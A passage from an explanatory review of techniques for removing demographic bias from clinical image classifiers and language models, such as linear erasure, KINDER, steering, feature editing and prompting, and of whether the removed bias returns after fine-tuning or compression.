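|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Untreated lungs only, linear | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated lungs only, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect a tube, same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect a tube, same diagnosis, best predictor | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

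LEACE seriously damaged the linear classifier. Before the edit, the classifier detected treated lungs more easily than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. Afterwards, treated lungs were much harder to detect, as we would expect from the theorem. Removing the shortcut also did not improve detection in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The neural network lost only 0.021 in AUROC because it could still use nonlinear information about the disease. Nonlinear predictors could likewise still detect the tube from nonlinear information. How much performance erasure loses and how much protection it gives depend mostly on whether the device's head is linear.

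The simplified formula overestimated the damage, predicting that comparisons between patients with and without tubes would lower the linear AUROC by 0.153 when they actually lowered it by 0.128. He and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete erasure in new patients. They also used photographs of faces, erasing one visible trait and predicting another. Across 85 pairs of traits, the predicted damage was off by less than 0.003 on average.

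### Erasing within each diagnosis

The last column of the table shows task-conditional LEACE, the alternative that He and colleagues propose. It has the same formula as LEACE but a different projection P. The method finds the direction in which the representation varies with the attribute among ill patients, does the same among healthy patients, and removes both directions. By design, it keeps the difference between groups that exists because disease is more common in one of them.

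A maker needs records of both the disease and the attribute to fit this eraser, but needs neither to apply it to new patients. The eraser recovered 76% of the linear AUROC that LEACE had lost. The best predictor detected the tube about equally well after either edit, and a neural network could still detect it after both.

The conditional goal is better suited to reducing underdiagnosis because it gives ill patients in both groups the same average linear score. However, it does not guarantee equal sensitivity at a threshold, and it may remove real differences in severity, the problem Petersen and colleagues raised.

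Task-conditional erasure needs enough patients in every combination of disease and attribute. Only 170 images in the Dunedin collection showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which left about 100 for estimating one of the method's two directions in a representation of 768 numbers. Among images without a collapsed lung, a linear predictor detected the tube slightly better after task-conditional erasure than after LEACE (0.651 against 0.608). A device maker would have the same difficulty with a rare disease in a small ethnic group. Biased labels are another risk, because the maker would fit the eraser to data that labels patients with missed diagnoses as healthy.

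The advantage also depends on how strongly the two traits are associated. In the face photographs, the conditional version reduced the loss from comparisons between groups by about two thirds for the most strongly associated pairs. It made almost no difference for moderately associated pairs and was very slightly worse for the weakest. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

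A third approach made matters worse. It uses each patient's recorded attribute to subtract the average difference between the groups from that patient's representation. In the X-rays, most of that difference reflected the collapsed lung rather than the tube, so subtracting it moved the representations of patients with a tube away from those of other patients with the same diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC for finding the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. EleutherAI warned about this kind of harm. A linear probe run on all patients together would not reveal it, which limits the value of probes as regulatory evidence.

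### Going beyond linear erasure

The obvious response to these leaks is to erase nonlinear information as well. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, attempt this in three steps:

1. Convert each representation into a longer list of numbers by multiplying it by random weights, adding random offsets and taking cosines.
2. Calculate each group's average in the new list.
3. Remove the directions in which those averages differ, and pass the rest to the head.

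The first step turns many nonlinear differences into differences in averages, which are easy to remove. In the earlier example, group A scored 1 or 3 and everyone in group B scored 2, so the averages were equal. The cosine of π times the score is −1 for everyone in group A and +1 for everyone in group B, so the averages now differ. KINDER can also compare how widely each group's values spread.

KINDER's guarantee is broader than LEACE's but still conditional. It equalises only the statistics its user chooses to compare, so the representation becomes fully independent of the attribute only if those statistics capture every relevant difference. Part of the theory also assumes that each group's representations are stretched or shifted versions of one shared pattern. Even if these conditions held, the theorem about perfect erasure would still apply. If an attribute is associated with the disease,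 KINDER could not hide it among patients with the same diagnosis without losing the disease signal.

Mogharabin and colleagues tested KINDER on several research datasets, including hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large US collection. The race gap here combines four measures of fairness, and the last column gives performance for the combination of race, sex and age where it was lowest.

| Version | Accuracy | Race gap | Worst-served subgroup |
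|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.9% | 23.2 | 65.8 |
| KINDER, with the head trained alongside it | 92.0% | 15.4 | 68.7 |
| KINDER, with a linear head | 80.6% | 22.5 | 68.7 |
| LEACE, with a linear head | 78.3% | 21.4 | 58.3 |

KINDER reduced the race gap substantially only when the researchers trained the network with the erasure step in place and kept the head from that training. With a new linear head, accuracy fell by 11 points and the race gap barely changed. The best result therefore supports KINDER as a way to train a fairer model, but it is only weak evidence that a maker could repair a finished one. KINDER also changes the length of the representation, so an existing head would not work unchanged.

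KINDER's advantage over LEACE, a linear erasure method, was inconsistent on other medical tasks. When models outlined structures in eye images, the score for the worst-served racial group rose from 77.4 to 80.4 with KINDER and to 80.3 with LEACE. On a dataset that pairs eye images with clinical notes, KINDER cut one model's ethnicity gap from 14.2 to 5.9, while LEACE widened it to 18.0. With a different model on the same data, the race gap was 6.9 with KINDER and 4.3 with LEACE.

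KINDER did not reliably reduce error for patients grouped by several attributes at once. In a test on MIMIC-IV that involved predicting a number instead of a category, it reduced one network's average error in the worst-served racial group from 3.24 to 3.07, but the error in the worst-served combination of race, sex and age rose from 5.55 to 7.01.

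## Can steering or feature editing remove bias from clinical language models?

Steering and feature editing have reduced bias in language models on simple tasks, but their effects on realistic clinical tasks have been small. The best results come from hiring, where one method cut racial and gender gaps to under 2.5 percentage points, but it was not tested on clinical notes. Instructing the model to ignore a characteristic takes far less effort, and has sometimes worked better than an edit and sometimes made bias worse. All the experiments used research models or general-purpose chatbots, not authorised devices.

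An image classifier usually turns each scan into a single representation, which an eraser can edit before it reaches the head. A language model computes a separate representation for every word at every layer, so anyone editing the model must choose which words and layers to edit, as well as what to change.

### Three interventions on one patient

Suppose a language model reads a hospital note and answers yes or no to the question "Is this patient at risk of becoming belligerent?" Its activation at the last word contains two numbers. One stands for signs of agitation in the note and equals 2. The other, a race signal, equals 3 if the note describes the patient as Black and 1 if it describes the patient as white. The model adds the two numbers and answers yes if the total is above 3.5.

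| Method (invented data) | Input | Intervention | Output, Black patient | Output, white patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The note | None | 5, yes | 3, no |
| Activation patching | The note and a second prompt, "The patient is white" | Copy the race signal (1) from the second prompt | 3, no | 3, no |
| Steering by subtraction | The note | Subtract 1 from the race signal | 4, yes | 2, no |
| Steering by clamping | The note | Set the race signal to 2, halfway between the groups | 4, yes | 4, yes |
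| Turning off a feature | The note | Set the "Black patient" feature to 0 | 3, no | 3, no |

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another.

The last row uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which may match a recognisable concept. A researcher can change one of these features before the autoencoder uses them to rebuild the activations. In this example, the "Black patient" feature is 2 for the Black patient and 0 for the white patient, so setting it to 0 lowers only the Black patient's race signal.

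Three of the edits give both patients the same answer, but that answer is yes with clamping and no with the other two. Equal answers therefore don't show which answer is right.

### Locating gender and race

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They asked it to write short fictional case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with particular diseases. Women made up 98% of its sarcoidosis patients, compared with about 64% in the US, and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 76%.

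The researchers took the activations for "Male" from the prompt "The patient is Male" and pasted them into the vignette prompt, trying one layer and one word at a time. They scored each location by how far the patch moved the model towards writing "Male":

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

A patch that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5. Patching the end of the disease's name in layer 18, a middle layer, produced the highest scores. At normal strength, this patch did not reliably change the patient's gender, but at double strength every vignette described a man and the text remained fluent. Activations from the word "prostate" had the same effect and also changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries.

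This controls gender precisely but does not correct the bias, because making every patient with sarcoidosis a man leaves the vignettes further from reality than when 98% were women.

Race was harder to locate and change than gender. In the model's output, 69% of sarcoidosis patients were Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% of real US patients. Early and middle layers both affected race, and patching a single layer changed race less often than it changed gender. Patching 11 neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers.

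Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to assign a gender or race to patients in real hospital summaries and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often for patients patched as female than for the same patients patched as male. The difference between patients patched as Black and as white was 8.25 points, but it varied widely across four wordings of the question (±5.8). Doctors diagnose depression more often in women and Black adults, so part of these differences may reflect real patterns.

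Patching also changed where the model ranked the correct diagnosis. The average shift was 0.24 places between men and women and 0.08 between Black and white patients, with only one case for each comparison. The researchers used patching to reveal bias and did not test whether it could remove any.

### Finding race-linked features in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, did test a remedy. They studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and looked for race-linked features in four steps:

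1. They ran discharge summaries of Black and white patients through each model and used an existing sparse autoencoder to split the middle layer's activations into about 16,000 features.
2. They recorded the highest value each feature reached in each summary.
3. They trained a probe to predict the patient's race from those values, using as few features as possible.
4. They read the passages that activated the most predictive features.

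Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the feature that best predicted race responded to references to African Americans. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Published feature labels did not reliably describe what the features responded to in hospital text. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in discharge summaries. A device maker that chose features by their labels could turn off the wrong ones.

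The researchers tested whether the race feature affected predictions by strengthening it while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature linked to white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' stated reasons mentioned race, so a clinician reading them would not have noticed the cause.

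These large effects show how much steering the feature can change the model's answers, not how much the feature influences ordinary predictions. The researchers chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers.

### Turning the features off

Ahsan and Wallace first tried to reduce bias in fictional vignettes. They compared turning off the main race feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table shows the share of vignettes that described a Black patient.

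| Condition and model | Before | With instruction | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The edit beat the instruction in all three conditions, but the researchers treated a lower share as better. The right target is the real share of patients, and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy) and uterine fibroids are both more common in Black women.

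The researchers then tried four more realistic tasks. In three, the model read a patient's hospital summary and looked for evidence of a condition. In the fourth, it decided whether to give pain relief in scenarios where every patient should receive it. The researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical cases and measured how much this changed the model's preference for yes over no. They turned off seven race-linked features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

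| Task and model | Gap before (Black minus white) | Effect of turning features off | Effect of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 0.15 | None | Overcorrected |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B | 0.18 | Narrowed by 0.03 | Narrowed |
| Pain relief, 2B | 0.17 | None | Narrowed |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 0.51 | Narrowed by 0.05 | Narrowed |
| Pain relief, 9B | −0.20 | None | Narrowed |

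These gaps are differences in log-odds. With a gap of 0.51, a model that gave a white patient a 50% chance of a yes would give an otherwise identical Black patient about 62%. Turning off the features would reduce that to about 61%. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five tests. Turning off race features in five layers at once did not improve the results.

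The edit could not have achieved much because the race features had little influence on these tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features when the task is simple but mixed with clinical concepts when the model reads a full case. If a feature for cocaine use also carries information about race, turning it off would discard evidence that the doctor needs. The autoencoders may also have missed something, because their developers trained them on the base versions of Gemma 2, while the experiments used versions trained to follow instructions.

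### The bias that neuron edits left behind

Hu and colleagues intervened on individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, whose results are covered in the discussion of neuron pruning, and two other models that made far fewer mistakes when inferring patients' race from hospital notes.

Qwen2.5-7B labelled 27 white patients as Asian, and reversing the neurons linked to racial terms corrected all of them. Mistral-7B labelled 16 white patients as Black, and the edit corrected 75%. At four times the strength, however, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases, and Mistral increasingly mislabelled the patients as Asian.

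Reversing neurons linked to countries and languages left some of the original bias in all three models. Bias remained in Llama even though the neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were the more active group, so a maker cannot assume that the most active neurons cause the bias.

### Steering on discharge summaries

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one word that indicated the patient's gender changed 25.1% of the answers overall and 53.5% of those about hypertension, although gender should not have affected any of them.

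The study compared its new method, trajectory-guided steering, with two existing steering methods and with changes to the prompt. Contrastive activation addition adds the same direction to the activations every time. FairSteer adds a direction only when a probe detects signs of bias. Trajectory-guided steering follows the model's preference for yes or no from layer to layer and uses the pattern to decide whether to adjust the final scores for those two answers, without editing activations.

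| Method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition* | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |
| FairSteer* | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |
| Trajectory-guided steering* | 17.7% | 1.2% | +146 |
| Instruction to use clinical findings only | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Instruction to be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |

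*Tested on about 70% of the documents.

Most of the original answers were correct, so making even a small percentage of them wrong could cancel out the gains from fixing errors. The two activation-steering methods barely improved accuracy, even though the researchers chose the settings using the test data, which tends to inflate measured accuracy.

These counts measure accuracy, not bias. For trajectory-guided steering, the best remedy in the study, Sakib and colleagues also measured how often changing a single irrelevant word, the patient's gender, changed the answer. The rate fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose for two of the 16 diseases.

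### Race representations in admissions and hiring

Two non-clinical studies tested more directly whether an edit developed in one setting works in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models fictional university and job applications in which only the applicant's name suggested race. Their bias score runs from 0 to 50 and measures how much decisions vary between racial groups when qualifications are identical.

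The researchers searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the model's activations. They trained these directions so that copying in another applicant's values would change the decision the same way as changing the name. They then replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average across races.

In Gemma 2B, this cut the bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Deleting the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant, so the resulting bias score of 0 was meaningless.

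The subspace found in admissions also worked in hiring, where it cut the score from 7.3 to 2.7 in a separate test. It failed when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, and the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%. When the application stated the applicant's race, the edit lowered bias, but no more than averaging the whole representation did. In the other model, Llama 3.2 3B, averaging reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring, and the subspace did not transfer usefully to other settings.

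*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports much better results. Karvonen and Marks gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions against bias worked well with simple prompts, but interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

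Their remedy is a form of clamping. For each activation v, they calculate

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is a direction of length 1 that separates two groups, and v·u is the activation's position along it. The target b is halfway between the two groups' average positions. The formula sets every activation's position along u to that midpoint and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers applied it for race and gender at every word and layer.

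The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in all tests and below 1 point in most. It worked even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples, and even when a CV suggested race only through membership of a university's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 points in two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Gemma 3.

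### Why the results disagree

The methods differ in how much of the model they change. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit at every word in every layer, while Nguyen and Tan applied theirs only at the last word in one layer. If a model carries information about race in several places, a local edit leaves other copies that the model can still use. This may also partly explain why turning off autoencoder features did so little, although extending that edit to five layers did not help.

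The value that replaces the original also matters. A midpoint keeps activations within their usual range, but zero may be a value that rarely occurs in the model. Karvonen and Marks found that setting race and gender directions to zero left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. Subtracting a fixed amount is risky because bias does not always favour the same group. The small Gemma model favoured white applicants over Black ones, while the larger models in the study of realistic hiring prompts favoured Black candidates.

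The difference in tasks may matter most for medicine. An applicant's race has no bearing on whether their experience suits a job, so a model can lose that information with little harm to its performance. In clinical notes, race is correlated with diseases, treatments and social circumstances that may matter to the patient's care. The hiring models were also larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 2 to 9 billion in the experiments on autoencoder features. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could apply the midpoint method to the same Gemma 2 models and clinical tasks that Ahsan and Wallace used.

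### Telling the model to ignore a characteristic

The obvious alternative to editing a model's internals is instructing the model to avoid bias. This takes almost no effort and does not require access to the model's activations, which device makers that build on closed commercial models usually do not have.

Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested this on six leading chatbots of late 2025 in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* They wrote one case about diagnosing epilepsy and one about treating it, each with an affluent and a poor version of the patient. Each chatbot answered each version ten times. The added instruction did not name any characteristic. For the diagnosis, it told the model to "think about the most likely diagnosis after all irrelevant facts are removed". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the affluent patient, then the poor one.

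| Model | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after | Treatment, before | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
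| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| All six | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

The instruction narrowed the average gap from 45 percentage points to 27 for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. It removed both gaps in GPT-5.2 and nearly removed them in Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse at diagnosis, with correct answers for the poor patient falling from 30% to 0%. Its treatment gap shrank from 80 points to 10, partly because it did worse for the affluent patient. Grok's diagnostic gap also narrowed, but mainly because its accuracy for the affluent patient fell sharply.

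With only ten answers per version, many of these changes could be due to chance. Sonnet's correct diagnoses fell from three to none, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five if the instruction had no effect. The patients also differed in more than wealth. In the diagnostic case, the affluent patient was a male banker from Texas and the poor patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico, so Bhansali and colleagues could not tell which characteristic caused the gap.

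Instructing models not to be biased has failed in other medical tests. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that three commercial models rated the urgency of identical symptoms differently depending on the patient's socioeconomic status, even with this instruction. The models' explanations rarely revealed this. A postcode alone consistently affected the ratings of only one of the three, so finding no postcode effect in one model would be poor evidence that another has none.

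The hiring experiments are another reason to test an instruction in the finished product, as FDA's discussion paper on generative devices envisages. An instruction that worked with a short prompt stopped working when the prompt included a company's own text. A clinical device might similarly combine the maker's instruction with a hospital's protocols, a long patient record and a doctor's request, any of which could change the instruction's effect.

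## Does removed bias return when the model is retrained?

Removed bias can return, because an edit removes a signal from the model but doesn't change the data from which the model learned to use it. In one language model, a pruned skill came back almost completely after two passes through the training data. In another, erasing gender information before fine-tuning barely changed the gaps measured afterwards. A gender edit to an image generator was more durable. No published study seems to have edited a clinical model to reduce bias, retrained it and measured the performance gap again. The evidence therefore comes from edited non-clinical models and unedited clinical research models.

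### How the bias comes back

Retraining may bring the bias back if the training labels reflect it. Suppose a maker has pruned the neuron that lowered group B's scores in the invented chest X-ray classifier, so the two groups now score alike. In each group, 120 patients score 0.6, and 40 of them are ill. If doctors missed those 40 in group B, the records list 40 of 120 as ill in group A and none of 120 in group B. Any model that can tell the groups apart will fit these labels better by giving group B lower scores. With correct labels, both groups would have 40 of 120 listed as ill, and knowing a patient's group would not improve the fit.

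For retraining to restore the bias, the model must also retain some trace of the group. It usually retains plenty, because X-ray embeddings hold demographic information redundantly, as Santos and colleagues found. Even training on unrelated data can revive a trace. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that networks recovered an erased logical clause after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. The weights moved mostly back along the path they had taken during erasure.

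A nonlinear layer can also recover what a linear edit left behind. Suppose that after linear erasure one number in the representation, z, is −1 for half of group A, +1 for the other half and 0 for everyone in group B. It averages zero in both groups, so a linear head cannot use it to separate them. The maker then replaces the linear head with a small neural network, which can compute

new score = old score − 0.2 + 0.2 × [max(0, z) + max(0, −z)]

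| Patients (invented data) | z | max(0, z) | max(0, −z) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first half | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group A, second half | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The underdiagnosis rate in group B rises from 10% back to 30%, even though the eraser still works as designed. Real representations also retain group information after linear erasure. In Askari and Golnari's tests, a nonlinear probe could still identify sex from the erased RAD-DINO representations with an AUROC of 0.994.

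### A pruned concept that came back

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the best-known experiment on relearning, reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They took three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models for up to eight epochs (full passes through the training data).

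The table shows F1, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Retrained, 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Retrained, 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

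DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained most of it in two epochs. Place names had been concentrated in its last layer, where 22% of neurons responded strongly to them. After retraining, only 9% of neurons in that layer did, and the fourth of the six layers had the highest share, at 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers. The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something similar before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" began responding to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

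The DistilGPT2 results are weaker. Pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the chosen ones, which would be surprising if the chosen neurons mattered most. The paper also gives two very different figures, 26% and 7%, for the share of place-name neurons in the last layer of the unpruned model.

The experiment did not concern bias or medicine, and the retraining data explicitly rewarded the models for finding place names. A disease classifier is not explicitly trained to recognise race or sex. It would relearn them only if they helped it to match its labels, as they do when the labels are biased or the disease is more common in one group. The experiment is still relevant because switching off half of a network's neurons did not stop it from relearning the concept, which reappeared elsewhere in the network. A maker that checked only whether the pruned neurons were still off would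 miss the relearned concept.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing bias from a general model protects the products built on it. They estimated the directions that carried gender in the word embeddings of the language model RoBERTa and subtracted them, a form of linear erasure. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs to predict people's occupations from online biographies.

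The edit weakened the general model's association between pronouns and jobs but had almost no effect on the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even at 50 times the normal strength, the pattern of gender gaps across occupations was nearly the same as with no edit (a correlation of 0.96).

The fine-tuning data explained far more than the general model's bias did. In a regression across all the experiments, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in women's sensitivity relative to men's. Reducing the general model's bias by as much as the edit had for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. Yet balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the gaps. Steed and colleagues point out that such counts are only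 a stand-in for bias in the data, because balancing them does not change the content of the biographies. A hospital that balanced the numbers of men and women in its local data could also find that the gaps barely change.

The study covered two English text classification tasks and used heavy fine-tuning, with more than 400,000 biographies in the full dataset. A small local update might disturb an edit less. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) offers some support for this. It compared general language models with versions further trained to follow instructions and found that their biases were almost perfectly correlated. Training that does not target a specific biased task seems to leave existing biases in place, and it might leave an edit in place too.

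Methods that build fairness into training have a better record of lasting through retraining. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that some of the benefit remained after models trained to be less biased were given a new final layer and fine-tuned with no further precautions. *RobustDebias* (2026) similarly reports a stable effect when fine-tuning continued on much larger datasets. Both studies changed the model through training, so their results are limited evidence of how long a direct edit lasts.

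### Edited models after fine-tuning

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a bias edit. The researchers edited an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that prompts such as "CEO" or "housekeeper" would produce men and women more equally. They then fine-tuned it on unrelated images, mostly anime. They used four methods: full fine-tuning, which can change every weight; LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones; DoRA, a variant of LoRA; and DreamBooth, which teaches the model a new subject from a handful of pictures.

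The table gives the average imbalance across six occupations. The paper defines zero as equal numbers of men and women.

| Fine-tuning | Never edited | Edited first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These averages support a milder conclusion than the paper's, which is that edits generally fail to persist. After every kind of fine-tuning, the edited model was still clearly more balanced than the unedited one. The paper also counts any change in the score as damage, even an improvement. Its largest "degradation", for teachers after LoRA, was a fall from 0.53 to 0.24, which is a move towards balance by the paper's own definition.

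The imbalance for individual occupations was less stable than the average. Full fine-tuning raised it from 0.50 to 0.70 for CEOs and from 0.52 to 0.72 for farmers, but lowered it for housekeepers. With only 30 images per occupation, chance could explain much of this. The result still matters to makers of clinical devices, because the average across diseases could stay stable while a gap reopens for one of them.

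Edits that change facts often decay more. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) inserted new facts into language models and then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, testing 254 configurations. On one set of facts, the edits' success rate fell by an average of 38% after full fine-tuning and 29% after LoRA. The average drop from full fine-tuning was 5% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2, so results from one model are a poor guide to another.

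Freezing the edited layers did not protect the edits. Fine-tuning only the other layers removed more of them than fine-tuning the whole model. An edit's effect depends on the input from earlier layers and on how later layers process the output, so a device maker cannot preserve it just by freezing the edited weights.

### Compression

Makers often compress a model to run it on cheaper or smaller hardware. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits, and its simplest form involves no retraining. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three language models on 12,148 questions about social groups. At 3 bits per weight, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. They also answered "unknown" less often. These changes tended not to show in overall scores.

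Whether quantising a model will increase or reduce bias is hard to predict. *You Never Know* (2024) found that quantising models that match images with text generally preserved accuracy but changed the gaps between demographic groups inconsistently. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) varied the precision across parts of medical image classifiers, taking patient groups into account. At an average of about 4 to 6 bits, this improved performance for the worst-served group compared with using 4 or 8 bits throughout. Neither study began with a model that had been edited to remove bias, but their results justify repeating subgroup tests after such a model is compressed.

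### What each update does to each edit

The table lists the likely effects of ordinary updates. These are inferences from how the edits work, because nobody seems to have tested these combinations of edit and update in a clinical device.

| Update | Pruning | Erasure | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting the final layer | Units stay off, unless the edit was in that layer | Eraser still fits; a nonlinear head may use leftovers | Direction still fits; the right strength may change |
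| Fine-tuning on local data | Other units can take over | Eraser is out of date | Direction may have moved |
| Quantisation | Units usually stay off | Rounding may leave small differences | Rounding may change the effect slightly |
| Replacing the base model | Units have no counterpart | Needs a new eraser | Needs a new direction |

Refitting the final layer is the mildest update, but it can still reopen a gap, as it did for the job classifier in the LEACE experiments. The type of head also matters. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of head trained on a frozen, unedited RAD-DINO. The most complex head, which also drew on earlier layers, had the highest AUROC for all eight findings, including 0.855 for pneumonia, compared with 0.791 for a simple linear head. But it tended to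 widen racial gaps for pneumonia and narrow them for lung lesions. Race was hardest to predict when the head used only early layers, yet that version had some of the largest gaps, so a probe for race would have been a poor way to predict which head was fairer.

Fine-tuning on local data changes the representations, so the old eraser may stop working. In the two-number example used to explain LEACE, the eraser leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with x₁ + 1. If fine-tuning adds 0.5 to x₁ for everyone in group B, the eraser leaves that difference in x₁ and copies it into x₂, so both numbers now carry information about the group.

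LoRA creates a similar problem for pruning. The pruned weights stay frozen at zero, but the model adds newly trained weights to them, and the sum may not be zero. A maker would have to set the added weights to zero in the same positions, and even then other units could relearn the signal.

Local fine-tuning can also create bias where there was little before. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced fairness in most of the unedited models tested, though one, GLoRIA, became fairer. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment of fine-tuning on data that are balanced and carefully selected, which a single hospital's records may not be.

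If the base model is replaced, the old edit no longer applies unless the two models are closely related. Neuron 300 in one network does not correspond to neuron 300 in a separately trained network, and the same is true of directions. Repeating the edit on the new model may not bring the same benefit, since erasure helped younger patients much less with RAD-DINO than with BiomedCLIP.

### Is re-applying the edit enough?

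Re-applying the old edit after retraining sometimes restores its effect, but a maker can't assume it will. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), which developed a set of weight changes that reduced bias in general versions of Llama and Mistral. Loading the same changes into the instruction-following versions also reduced bias strongly, with little loss of language ability. The paper also suggests that any model fine-tuned from an unbiased one will stay essentially unbiased. The experiment doesn't show this, because it added the changes after fine-tuning, and the results from RoBERTa count against it.

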